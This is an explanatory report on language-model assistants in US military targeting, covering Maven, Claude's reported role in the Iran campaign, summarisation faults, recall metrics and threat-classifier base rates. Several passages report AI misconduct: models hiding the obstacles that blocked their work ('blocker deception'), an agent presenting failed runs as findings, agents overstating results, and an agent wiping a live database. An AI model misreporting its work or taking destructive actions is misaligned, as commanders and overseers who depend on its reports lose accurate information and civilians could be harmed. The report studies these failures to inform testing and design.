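# Language-Model Assistants in Military Command Centres: Summaries, Threat Warnings and Fires

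## How sensor reports lead to fires, and where a language-model assistant fits

Armed forces use the word "fires" to mean attacking a target with artillery, missiles, bombs or other weapons. A command centre sits between the sensor that detects something and the crew that launches the weapon. Its staff collect reports, interpret them and present options to a commander with the authority to order a strike. They long did this with paper maps, radios and telephones, and later with spreadsheets and slides. The US military now does much of this work with an AI decision-support system, which is software that gathers data, produces assessments or options and passes on the decisions, which a person formally makes. The main system it uses is the Maven Smart System, or Maven, which the data company Palantir builds. Since late 2024, Maven has also included a language model, the type of program behind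 chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. Staff can question it in ordinary English.

### From a satellite picture to a rocket launcher

In the summer of 2020, soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps, a large Army headquarters, reviewed satellite images at a command post at Fort Liberty in North Carolina. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), a program had scanned the same images moments earlier and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. The soldiers checked the program's choice and confirmed it. The system then sent a message to a HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher.

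The full path has six steps, which U.S. Pacific Command lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Together they make up the targeting cycle. For the tank they run roughly as follows:

- Find: an analyst or a program notices the object in the picture.
- Fix: analysts settle what it is and exactly where it is.
- Track: staff keep a running record of its position, movement and presumed identity, so that a report an hour later attaches to the same vehicle. The record itself also goes by the name "track".
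- Target: someone formally proposes the tank for attack (a nomination), other staff choose a suitable weapon and check the rules and the surroundings, and the commander approves or refuses.
- Engage: the launcher crew receives the order and fires.
- Assess: analysts study new images to see what the rocket did, and their findings shape the next list of targets.

Each step starts from the conclusions of the previous one. A launcher crew works from a location and a target description, and ordinarily never sees the satellite picture. If the soldiers had mistaken a farm vehicle for a tank, the crew would have received a message in the same form.

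Different people in the command centre need different information from the same data. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, gives examples. An air defender wants a list of airborne objects that might be threats, with the friendly units able to intercept them. A corps fires officer wants likely threats in order of priority, with the units best placed to engage each. A logistics planner wants to know who will run short of ammunition. A combatant commander, the senior officer responsible for a whole region or function, wants to hear about unusual enemy behaviour and what might deter it.

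How long this process takes depends mostly on whether staff anticipated the target. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that staff know about early enough to plan for. For air strikes, the plan follows the joint air tasking cycle, a 72-hour timetable that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe stage by stage.

| Hours before the day of flying | What staff do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's guidance into aims | Air operations directive |
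| 60 to 36 | Develop, nominate and rank targets | Prioritised target list |
| 48 to 18 | Match weapons to targets, then aircraft, crews and tankers to weapons | Master air attack plan |
| 18 to 12 | Write out refuelling, callsigns and radio frequencies | Air tasking order |
| 0, for 24 hours | Fly the missions and adapt to events | Strikes |
| During and after | Assess the effects | Reports for the next target list |

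Even when everything works, three or four days pass between the guidance and the strike. The timetable dates back to the Vietnam War, and one of the two researchers saw it frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Staff still build much of the target list in Excel and PowerPoint, and different commands end up with different versions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that such version errors can lead to civilian harm or friendly fire. These failures in the existing process matter when judging the software that replaces it.

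Dynamic targeting deals with targets that nobody planned for. If the tank turns up on a road this afternoon, staff ask the same questions about it in minutes or hours. Air commanders hold back only a few aircraft to respond in under 72 hours. A commander may also suddenly want several dozen long-planned targets hit tomorrow. That is too many for those aircraft, and the request comes too late for the ordinary timetable. Much of the pressure for faster software comes from such cases.

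### Three kinds of software under one name

News reports often say that "AI" found or chose a target. In Maven that could refer to any of three quite different things.

One is image recognition, or computer vision. Engineers train a program on many labelled pictures until it can mark similar objects in new ones. For the tank, the program outputs a box around some pixels, a label and usually a score. Maven draws these boxes in yellow on live satellite or drone video, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The Pentagon began Project Maven, the wider programme from which the platform grew, in 2017 because it had far more video than its people could watch. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85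 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery.

The data platform probably accounts for more of the change. It joins feeds that arrive in incompatible formats, puts them on one map, and passes target information from one desk to the next. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such tools his people spent about 97 percent of their time putting data together and 3 percent analysing it. The platform must keep the image, the location and the later radar report attached to the same object, even if it can't recognise what the object is. Attaching one of them to the wrong object can be as serious as mislabelling the object.

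Staff may use a language model as an assistant that answers questions or sends them reports. An officer might ask which armoured vehicles have appeared near a road since yesterday, and which of them have moved. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for imagery and mapping, described language models that take in thousands of computer-vision detections and look for patterns over time. Such a model works from labels produced by another program, so if the label "tank" is wrong, the model can repeat the error in a well-written paragraph.

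A language model can write fluent text that is false because of how it generates text. The program breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given all the tokens so far, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers set the numbers it uses to calculate those probabilities by training it on enormous amounts of writing, then on answers that people or automatic checks have marked as good. No step in this process checks the tank itself. The model can write "The tank is decommissioned" or "The tank is operational" equally easily, and if it never receives the one report with the word "decommissioned", it may well write that the tank is operational. Good grammar and a confident tone are therefore very weak evidence that a statement is true.

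Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) includes an argument from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. He argues that a model performs a limited number of operations per token, so it must sometimes invent an answer when a task needs more computation than its tokens allow. The limit is real for an answer of fixed length, but developers can partly get around it by having the model write out intermediate steps or by having an ordinary program calculate distances and counts exactly. The argument is better as a reason to design systems this way than as proof that models fail at every hard task.

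An agent is a language model running in a loop with other software. It searches a database, reads the result, chooses the next search and repeats this until the job is done. An agent set to watch the road could spot the new detection, look up which launchers are within range and draft an option before any officer asked. An agent can also act on its mistakes. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One about a company whose agent wiped a live database.

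### Maven as it stands

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco define an AI decision-support system by six functions, and Maven performs all six in handling the tank. It *ingests* the satellite image and reports on friendly launchers. It *generates* information for a particular user, such as a ranked list of threats for the fires officer. It *enables* that officer to build a display for the current task. After a person approves the target, it *automates* the message that carries the order. It *shares* its picture with other headquarters, and it *interfaces* with older military software, so nobody has to retype coordinates.

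The Army's version of Maven connects to AFATDS, the system the Army and Marine Corps use to control their artillery. Maven can read the state of the firing units from AFATDS and send back target assignments and fire orders. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a user selects a detection, compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same window. The connection removes the need to retype coordinates, which was slow and caused errors but also made someone read them.

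The data include satellite intelligence on possible targets, readiness reports from friendly units and social media posts (Breaking Defense, 2025). US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, connected 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown considerably. The language-model tools are layered on top of these data. One answers questions about documents that a user uploads, another lets staff set up assistants with access to their own organisation's information, and a third lets them build functions around a language model without writing code.

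Maven's use has grown quickly, from more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 that September. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reported that every combatant command had licences by early 2026 and that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October. Not all users work on strikes, as the Pentagon also uses Maven for logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*.

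It is less clear who runs Maven. From 2022 NGA handled the computer vision, while the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for Maven's licences and managed its text functions. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered all oversight of the platform moved to the CDAO. On 13 November the Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026), and Cameron Stanley still leads it. When Vincent asked later that month who directs the Maven programme, the Pentagon would not confirm a name (*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). An anonymous source told her that the previous director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, no longer held the post. For now, no official below Stanley and his deputy is publicly identified as responsible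 for the system.

Other armed forces use or are testing similar systems. NATO allies use Maven itself, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco name Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and Chinese experiments with systems for both battlefield and strategic decisions. They find that the systems differ substantially, but that each draws intelligence from many sources to support military decisions, usually about targets. Figures for Maven can't be assumed to hold for the others, because the data, approval rules and kinds of target may all differ.

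### The Agent Network

On 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon announced a further step, from assistants that wait for questions to agents that work all the time. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". (The Defense Department has also used the name Department of War since 2025, alongside its legal name.) The CDAO leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The contractors are Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company whose software coordinates agents.

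In its announcement, the Pentagon said that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This is clear about who gives the order but less clear about the stage before. Agents that scan thousands of reports and present a few options have already left a great deal out, and the Pentagon did not explain what it counts as selecting.

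"Launched" here means that the June announcement marked the start of a programme. On its website, the CDAO described a phased project that begins with a common framework for agents and deploys the first targeting agents within the first year. The Pentagon promised testing and operational evaluation along the way. Many other defence offices are also building their own agents. An intelligence security official outside the project told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

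### What the speed figures count

The best-known claim for Maven is that 20 people now do the work of 2,000. It comes from an assessment of the 18th Airborne Corps by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which found that a cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff behind it. CSIS places the result in exercises of 2023 and 2024, while Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022. The assessment compares an exercise with a war about twenty years earlier, and other equipment also changed in that time. The figure describes labour and pace and does not include an error rate.

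The daily totals are less certain, and most come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven. Citing her, GZERO Media (2026) reports that the system could *process* around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet retelling an excerpt from the book, says American forces *hit* fewer than 100 a day at first, then 1,000, then 5,000, and attributes the figures to NGA officials. CSIS cites the book for an anonymous NGA official's claim of a fivefold gain in targeting speed from language models, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Multiplying 100 by ten and then by five gives 5,000, so these figures look like versions of one estimate from NGA, which helped to build the system.

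Strike counts from the Iran war help check these figures. The United States began its campaign, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 by 5 March. Stanley later gave a figure of 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Nobody reported anything near 5,000 strikes in a day, so "processed" is much the more likely reading. Processing could still mean glancing at a detection or finishing a nomination. The unit being counted also varies between reports. An earlier MeriTalk article described an Army goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, which counted dismissing a target as a decision.

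Even the first day's 1,000 strikes do not measure what AI added. CSIS calls that number ten times what was possible before Maven. Yet Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, described the campaign as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, when there was no Maven. If he was counting targets, the gain looks much smaller than tenfold. How much a force can strike also depends on aircraft, munitions and months of earlier planning, and Manson herself told Tech Policy Press that the first-day total was not necessarily due to AI.

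### What Claude did in the Iran campaign

Maven's language model in this period was Anthropic's Claude. CSIS states that Anthropic was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified networks, and that Claude had powered Maven's language functions until the time CSIS was writing. Accounts differ on what Claude did in the war.

Officials said the least about which AI tools were used. Cooper spoke of "a variety of advanced AI tools" that sift data in seconds. When Manson spoke to Tech Policy Press, Central Command had not publicly named Maven, but her own sources had named both Maven and Claude. By September, Stanley openly credited Maven with helping to strike the 13,000 targets. The Pentagon declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether it was still using Claude, citing operational security.

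The press accounts rely on unnamed sources and differ in what they attribute to the model. The Washington Post, in a version carried by The News International, cited three people familiar with the system who said that Maven was helping with real-time targeting and prioritizing targets. The article described Claude as embedded in Maven. A summary in Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* likewise credits target suggestions, logistics tracking and intelligence summaries to the system that contains Claude. The Wall Street Journal went further, reporting that the military uses Claude itself to sift intelligence, flag targets and run simulations, according to Newser's *Pentagon Got Help From Claude in Iran*. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, goes furthest, writing that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets, rank them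 by strategic importance and produce new lists after a strike.

These reports indicate that Claude was inside Maven and that the military used it during the campaign. Whether it put any particular object on a target list is not public. A computer-vision model may have found a given radar site, an ordinary ranking algorithm may have placed it near the top, and Claude may have written the paragraph that an officer read about it. A journalist could fairly describe all of that as Maven with Claude producing a target. Klare describes what the combined system can do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* also noted that many people suggested, without evidence, a link between Claude and the missile strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the campaign.

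The model may also change. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on use, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude within six months. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of them, if any, would run inside Maven. Replacing the model would leave the feeds, the yellow boxes and the link to the artillery in place, but test results for the old model's summaries and recommendations might not apply to the new one.

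## Summarising satellite and sensor data for a commander

Suppose a satellite photographs a farm near a bridge at 06:10. At 10:00 an officer asks an assistant whether any rocket launchers are in range of the bridge, and it replies in a few sentences. The assistant may never have processed the photograph. In one workflow that Palantir published in March 2026, as CSIS describes it, an outside AI system detected objects, Maven took in the detections as data, and a language-model agent answered questions about them. Information that travels this way is converted five times. A program detects an object, the platform stores it as a record, a search picks out relevant records, the model drafts an answer, and a screen or a voice presents it. Each conversion discards some detail, as any summary must, but nobody knows in advance which details the decision will depend on.

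### From pixels to a sentence

The vision program finds a vehicle under a net beside a barn and scores it against each of its labels, for example 0.71 for "rocket launcher" and 0.22 for "farm machinery". It draws a box around the vehicle and keeps the higher-scoring label. The other label is usually lost at this point, along with nearly everything outside the box, such as a washing line or a ploughed field. If the training pictures included no irrigation rigs, the program gives a rig the nearest label it has. Because cloud can block the sensors, an empty patch on the map can mean either that the field is empty or that no sensor could see it.

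Many current language models also accept images directly, so they don't have to rely on a single label. But the software around them often shrinks a large picture or cuts it into tiles first, and shrinking can reduce a vehicle from a dozen pixels to two.

Next the platform turns the box into a row in a database, with a type, coordinates, a time, a sensor and perhaps a score. Details that don't fit a field are lost. People's reports are increasingly entered as structured data too. According to *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026), all Marine units have had to report their operations through ODIN, a tool inside Maven, since 7 July 2026. Marines enter structured data points instead of narrative text, and AI tools combine the entries into a dashboard. This is faster than compiling documents by hand, and a computer can count the entries without interpreting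 prose. However, a sergeant who would once have written "looks like Tuesday's truck, but the light was poor" may now find fields for the type and number of vehicles. Unless the form also has room for remarks, the sergeant can't record the doubt.

The time of a sighting is also easy to get wrong. An image taken at 06:10 might arrive at 07:30 and be labelled at 08:15. If the row keeps only the last of these times, the sighting will look about two hours more recent than it is.

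Some information never reaches a database because it stays in the slides and spreadsheets that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found in individual units. An assistant can't retrieve these files unless it is connected to the computers that store them.

The third step is retrieval. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a headquarters with well over a hundred feeds produces far more, so a search program selects what the model receives. A database query finds records that meet exact conditions, such as every launcher reported within 30 kilometres since midnight, so it misses a launcher that someone logged as a truck. A similarity search converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, using a model trained to give similar numbers to passages with similar meanings. It then returns the twenty or so passages closest to the question. This finds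 reports with different wording, but similarity to the question is a poor guide to importance. A patrol's note that a farmer keeps an irrigation rig under a net has little in common with a question about rocket launchers. If the rig is really a launcher, the note could be the most useful record in the system, but the search may rank it too low for the model to receive it.

When the model shortens text for a summary, words of doubt are among the easiest to cut because the sentence is still grammatical without them. For example, "possible launcher, unconfirmed" becomes "a launcher". If a brigade's summary feeds a division's summary and then a corps's, those words could be cut at any of the three stages.

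The way a summary is presented can undo careful work in the earlier steps. CSIS reports that Maven lets people check and confirm the labels its vision programs produce. In a paragraph of text, however, a confirmed label looks the same as an unconfirmed one unless the designer marks the difference. A spoken answer is worse, because an officer listening through a headset can't click on a sentence and has no map in view to show that half the area is blank.

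### Six faults

The table gives invented examples of the main faults, all from the same farm.

| Fault | What the records contain | What the summary states |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A vehicle under a net, and nothing about a crew | "The crew is preparing to fire." |
| Omission | Families have sheltered in the barn since last night | Nothing about the barn |
| Dropped uncertainty | "Possible launcher, unconfirmed" | "A launcher" |
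| Old data as current | Last image at 09:40, question at 16:00 | "A launcher is beside the barn." |
| One source counted twice | One detection, which a brigade report and a corps report both repeat | "Three sources indicate a launcher." |
| Silence about a missing feed | Ground radar offline since midnight | "No movement overnight." |

Omissions are harder to catch than invented facts, because a reader can ask for the source of a claim only if it is on the page. *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of 50 simulated tax cases by the data company Surge AI, gives a civilian example. A client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. The AI agent correctly answered that either date would keep a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that her right to the break would run out around the end of August 2027, so she could lose it if the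 sale slipped past then.

Old data is a familiar danger in targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 among the mistakes that large and careful staffs have made. The embassy had moved about three years earlier, and George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that none of the databases used to check targets had its correct location. A language model can add to this problem by shortening "was, at 09:40" to "is" in a fluent summary, so that old data reads as current.

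People double count too, and coverage of Maven provides a real example. CSIS wrote that the system can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", and Terrill's article on ODIN quotes that sentence. An assistant that searched for opinions on Maven could return both pages and report that two sources agree, when one is only quoting the other. CSIS gave no accuracy figure for its judgement. Repetition is harder to notice in intelligence data because each headquarters tends to reword what it passes on.

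The last row of the table matters most to anyone choosing a model this winter. In November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two of the company's tests, they failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The release's safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), discusses this behaviour in a section on "blocker deception". The card's summary, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), adds that the new models performed about as well as the old one on most alignment evaluations. A newer model can therefore match its predecessor overall and still be worse at telling a watch officer what blocked its work. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

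These were not military tests, and a missing file in an office task differs greatly from a dead radar, but the two problems have the same structure. A search of a feed that has stopped returns an empty list, and so does a search of a working feed on a quiet night. If the model doesn't report which of these happened, the officer can't tell from the text. OpenAI is also among the companies whose models might replace Claude in Maven.

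### Measuring support and recall

A tester can measure a summary's support, which is the share of its claims that the sources back up, and its recall, which is the share of the facts in the sources that it includes. Critical recall counts only facts that could change the decision.

Here are ten invented facts about the farm:

1. At 06:10 an image shows a vehicle under a net beside the barn.
2. At 09:40 a second image shows it in the same place.
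3. The vision program labels it a rocket launcher, with a score of 0.71.
4. It is about nine metres long.
5. Two fuel drums stand by the barn door.
6. The track to the main road is clear.
7. The nearest friendly unit is 14 kilometres away.
8. A friendly convoy will cross the bridge at noon (critical).
9. Two days ago a patrol saw the farmer put an irrigation rig under a net there (critical).
10. Several families have sheltered in the barn since last night (critical).

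The assistant writes: "A vehicle is under a net beside the barn. It was in the same place at 06:10 and 09:40. Image analysis labels it a rocket launcher. Its crew is preparing to fire. A friendly convoy crosses the bridge at noon."

The sources back four of the summary's five claims, so support is 80%. The summary includes four of the ten facts, so recall is 40%. Of the three critical facts, it includes only the convoy, so critical recall is 33%. An officer who reads it will probably conclude that there are two hours left to save the convoy. The two missing critical facts suggest that the "launcher" may be a farm machine and that a strike on it could kill several families.

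Deleting the invented sentence about the crew would raise support to 100% but leave critical recall at 33%. A developer who tracks only support can therefore improve the score by making the assistant write less. Pasting all ten records into the summary would bring both figures to 100%, but the officer would then have to read the raw reports.

Critical recall takes more work to measure than support does. Someone who knows the job has to mark the critical facts before seeing the summary. They have to do this separately for each question, because a detail that is minor for an artillery officer, such as the clear track, can be major for someone planning a patrol.

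The tester also has to compare the summary with everything the headquarters held. Suppose the search missed both the patrol's report and the one about the families, so the model received only one critical fact and included it. Critical recall measured against what the model received would be 100%, and the test would miss the most important failure, which was in the search.

An average can also hide how many summaries are incomplete. If a system includes 90% of critical facts, each case has three, and the misses are independent, the chance that a summary includes all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. More than a quarter of the summaries would leave out a fact that could change the decision. Real misses probably cluster, because one failed search can lose several facts at once, so a test should also count how many summaries contain every critical fact.

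### How well current models do

No military test of this kind is public. Maven's support and critical recall are unknown outside the programme, as is how often its language models misdescribe satellite images. CSIS describes the system in detail but gives no error rate for the labels or the summaries.

One small published trial did use a military document. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025), two researchers at Tampere University in Finland, asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise a handbook, a passage from a handbook and a mission report. They judged that it did well and kept the essential points when they asked for other lengths and formats. They reported no score, and Copilot then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model several generations old, so both the good result and its limits are weak evidence about today's systems. It is more relevant today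 that Copilot gave different suggestions about what to summarise, for no apparent reason, when they repeated a conversation on a different day. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so a tester should ask the same question many times and look at the worst answer as well as the typical one.

The more useful recent evidence comes from office work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders marked the results against the standards Epoch applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such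 as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

One of the errors would be dangerous in a command centre. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A model summarising sensor data could similarly report a missing radar feed as a fact about the area the radar covers, and offer an explanation for it.

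Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. In the research tasks the models struggled to pick out the key findings, a skill close to what critical recall measures. This suggests that a high benchmark score is weak evidence of a good summary. But if Epoch graded both rounds the same way, Anthropic's best result rose by 17 points within weeks, so any figure here could be out of date by the spring.

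Perhaps the nearest thing to public evidence on overhead images is a result from the same test, in which two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch often does that kind of research from satellite pictures and building permits. But the grade covers the whole analysis, so it doesn't show how well the models read the pictures, or whether they had to read any. A data centre is also far larger and easier to identify than a vehicle under a net.

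Evidence on whether a model's stated confidence is reliable is indirect and mostly discouraging. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the statements it marks "80%" are true. Another Epoch study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars of computing time, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results. The study measured research ability and did not record stated confidence levels, so it can't give a calibration figure for summaries, but it shows that a capable model's account of its own performance needs checking.

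When a language model gives its confidence as a percentage, it generates that number the same way it generates the rest of its answer. The percentage is useful only after testers have compared many such percentages with how often the answers were correct, using data similar to what the headquarters will use. The vision program's 0.71 needs the same check. How often such a label is wrong also depends on how rare launchers are (see the next section).

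### Design choices and their costs

The most valuable addition is a source and an observation time for every claim. Both are part of provenance, the record of where a statement came from, when it was observed, and who has changed it since. The model should attach only a record number to each claim, and an ordinary program should then fetch the time and sensor from the database, so the model can't misquote them. If records also keep the number of the original observation, the program can merge the brigade's and corps's versions with the original and display one source instead of three.

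Linking each sentence to its source requires more than screen space. Every feed has to preserve the origin of its data, which slides and spreadsheets generally don't. A real link can also point to a record that doesn't support the sentence, so someone has to check the links too. Some readers may not have clearance for the source. Maven has a tool to help staff decide what they may disclose to allies, a process that CSIS calls notoriously slow, and a summary with its sources attached gives them more to clear. Provenance also can't establish that a source was honest, a problem covered in the later section on testing against deception.

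Fixed words for probability deal with dropped uncertainty. The US intelligence standard ICD 203 ties seven phrases to ranges:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Under the standard, analysts also must not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse how probable an event is with how good the evidence is.

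An assistant can use the fixed probability words and still get the probability wrong. Suppose a vehicle is likely a launcher, at 70%, and a launcher in that condition would likely work, also at 70%. The chance that it is a working launcher is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, which is roughly even. A model that merges the two statements into "likely a working launcher" overstates the probability. A program, not the model, should therefore do the multiplication and choose the word from a tested number. Where no tested number exists, the fixed words make a guess look official, which may be worse than plain "possibly".

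Showing contrary evidence first compensates for flaws in the similarity search as well as helping the reader, because the system has to run a second search for reasons why the vehicle might be something else. That search is much more likely to find the irrigation rig, but it takes extra time and computing. Putting objections first also makes weak ones prominent, and an officer who has read many of them may skip the next. A person or a separate program should judge which objections are serious, since the models in Epoch's November test preferred their own output to better human work.

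Finally, designers should let the assistant answer "unknown". Developers teach a model to guess when they reward answers but give no credit for answering "unknown". But an assistant that always answers "unknown" is useless even though it never makes a false claim, so testers need to report how often it declines to answer as well as how often it is right. Each "unknown" also needs a reason beside it, because "we looked and found nothing", "nobody looked" and "the radar is down" call for different actions. Designers shouldn't rely on the model to report that the radar is down. A few lines of ordinary code can compare each feed's last message with its expected schedule and put a warning above the summary, regardless of what the model has written. Testers can check this by switching a feed off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar test for office work, using a broken search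 tool, in its section on deceiving users.

With these choices, the summary of the farm might read: "Unknown whether the vehicle beside the barn is a launcher. Against: a patrol saw the farmer cover an irrigation rig there two days ago. For: image analysis labels it a launcher (images at 06:10 and 09:40, score 0.71). Several families have sheltered in the barn since last night. A friendly convoy crosses the bridge at noon. No reports about a crew." It includes all three critical facts, though it takes several seconds longer to read. It also makes it obvious to the officer that the next step is to get someone to look under the net before noon.

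## Classifying threats and setting the threshold

Looking under the net would show whether the vehicle beside the barn is a rocket launcher, but it might not show whose it is and almost certainly wouldn't show whether anyone is about to fire it. An officer who sees only the word "threat" on a screen can't tell which of these three questions has been answered.

### Four judgements about one vehicle

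| Judgement | Possible evidence at the farm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: an object is there | A warm shape under the net | It may be an irrigation rig |
| Classification: it is a certain kind of object | Launch tubes showing at one edge | It may belong to a friendly unit |
| Identification: it is a particular model with a known owner | Markings, or a track leading back to an enemy depot | Its crew may have abandoned it |
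| Hostile intent: someone is about to use force with it | A crew loading rockets and aiming at the bridge | It may be a drill |

A sharper picture of the launch tubes makes the classification more certain but doesn't show who owns them. Both sides in Ukraine use the T-72 tank, so an officer there couldn't decide which tanks to attack from a tank classifier alone, even a perfect one.

Hostile intent is the hardest to judge from a picture because it concerns what people plan to do. In open war, the rules may allow an attack on an enemy launcher whatever its crew is doing. Intent matters more when an unknown aircraft approaches a ship, as one approached the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988. The next section covers that incident.

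In *Sensing the Threat* (2026), Pierson, who used to direct analysis at NGA, argues that computer vision is mature and that agencies should make it their default for detection and monitoring. But Pierson sets a higher standard for targeting. An analyst can often manage with "tank or truck", while a targeting officer may need to tell a T-72 from a T-90. The labelled pictures needed for that distinction are hard to get and go out of date as enemies modify their equipment. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said in Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025) that telling enemy from non-enemy takes "layers" of data and that analysts always look for corroboration.

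Recognising a vehicle that staff have already seen is also difficult. *Front-to-Back* (2026) tested seven vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, on 500 cases from recordings in South Africa. Each model saw a vehicle from the front and had to pick the same vehicle, seen from behind, out of at least three candidates. The best model was right 76.6% of the time when it saw only the vehicle, while people were right 92.2% of the time. If a tracking system confuses a passing truck with a launcher it was following, the truck gets the launcher's label.

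### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose sensors pick up 10,000 objects a day, of which 100 are real threats. A classifier catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. It therefore flags 90 threats and 495 harmless objects (5% of 9,900). Only 90 of the 585 flags, or about 15%, are correct.

| Measure | What it asks | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | What share of harmless objects does the classifier flag? | 495 of 9,900, or 5% |
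| Miss rate | What share of threats does it fail to flag? | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| Precision | What share of its flags are right? | 90 of 585, or 15% |
| Calibration | Of the objects it scores at 70%, are about 70% threats? | These counts can't show it |

A supplier could truthfully advertise this classifier as 95% accurate, because it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 objects correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

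The result depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all observed objects that are threats. On a quiet day with 10 threats among the 10,000 objects, fewer than 2% of the flags would be right. During an offensive with 1,000 threats, 67% would be right. If half the pictures in a test set showed threats, 95% of the same classifier's flags would be right. Buyers therefore need to know how common threats were in the test.

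Real volumes can be far larger. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) spoke of "millions of detects" a day at NGA. If a classifier wrongly flagged 5% of one million harmless detections, staff would face 50,000 false alarms.

### When a second check helps

Suppose every flagged object goes through a second check of equal quality, and staff keep only those that both checks flag. The second check flags 81 of the 90 threats and about 25 of the 495 harmless objects, so about 77% of the remaining flags are right. But the number of missed threats rises from 10 to 19.

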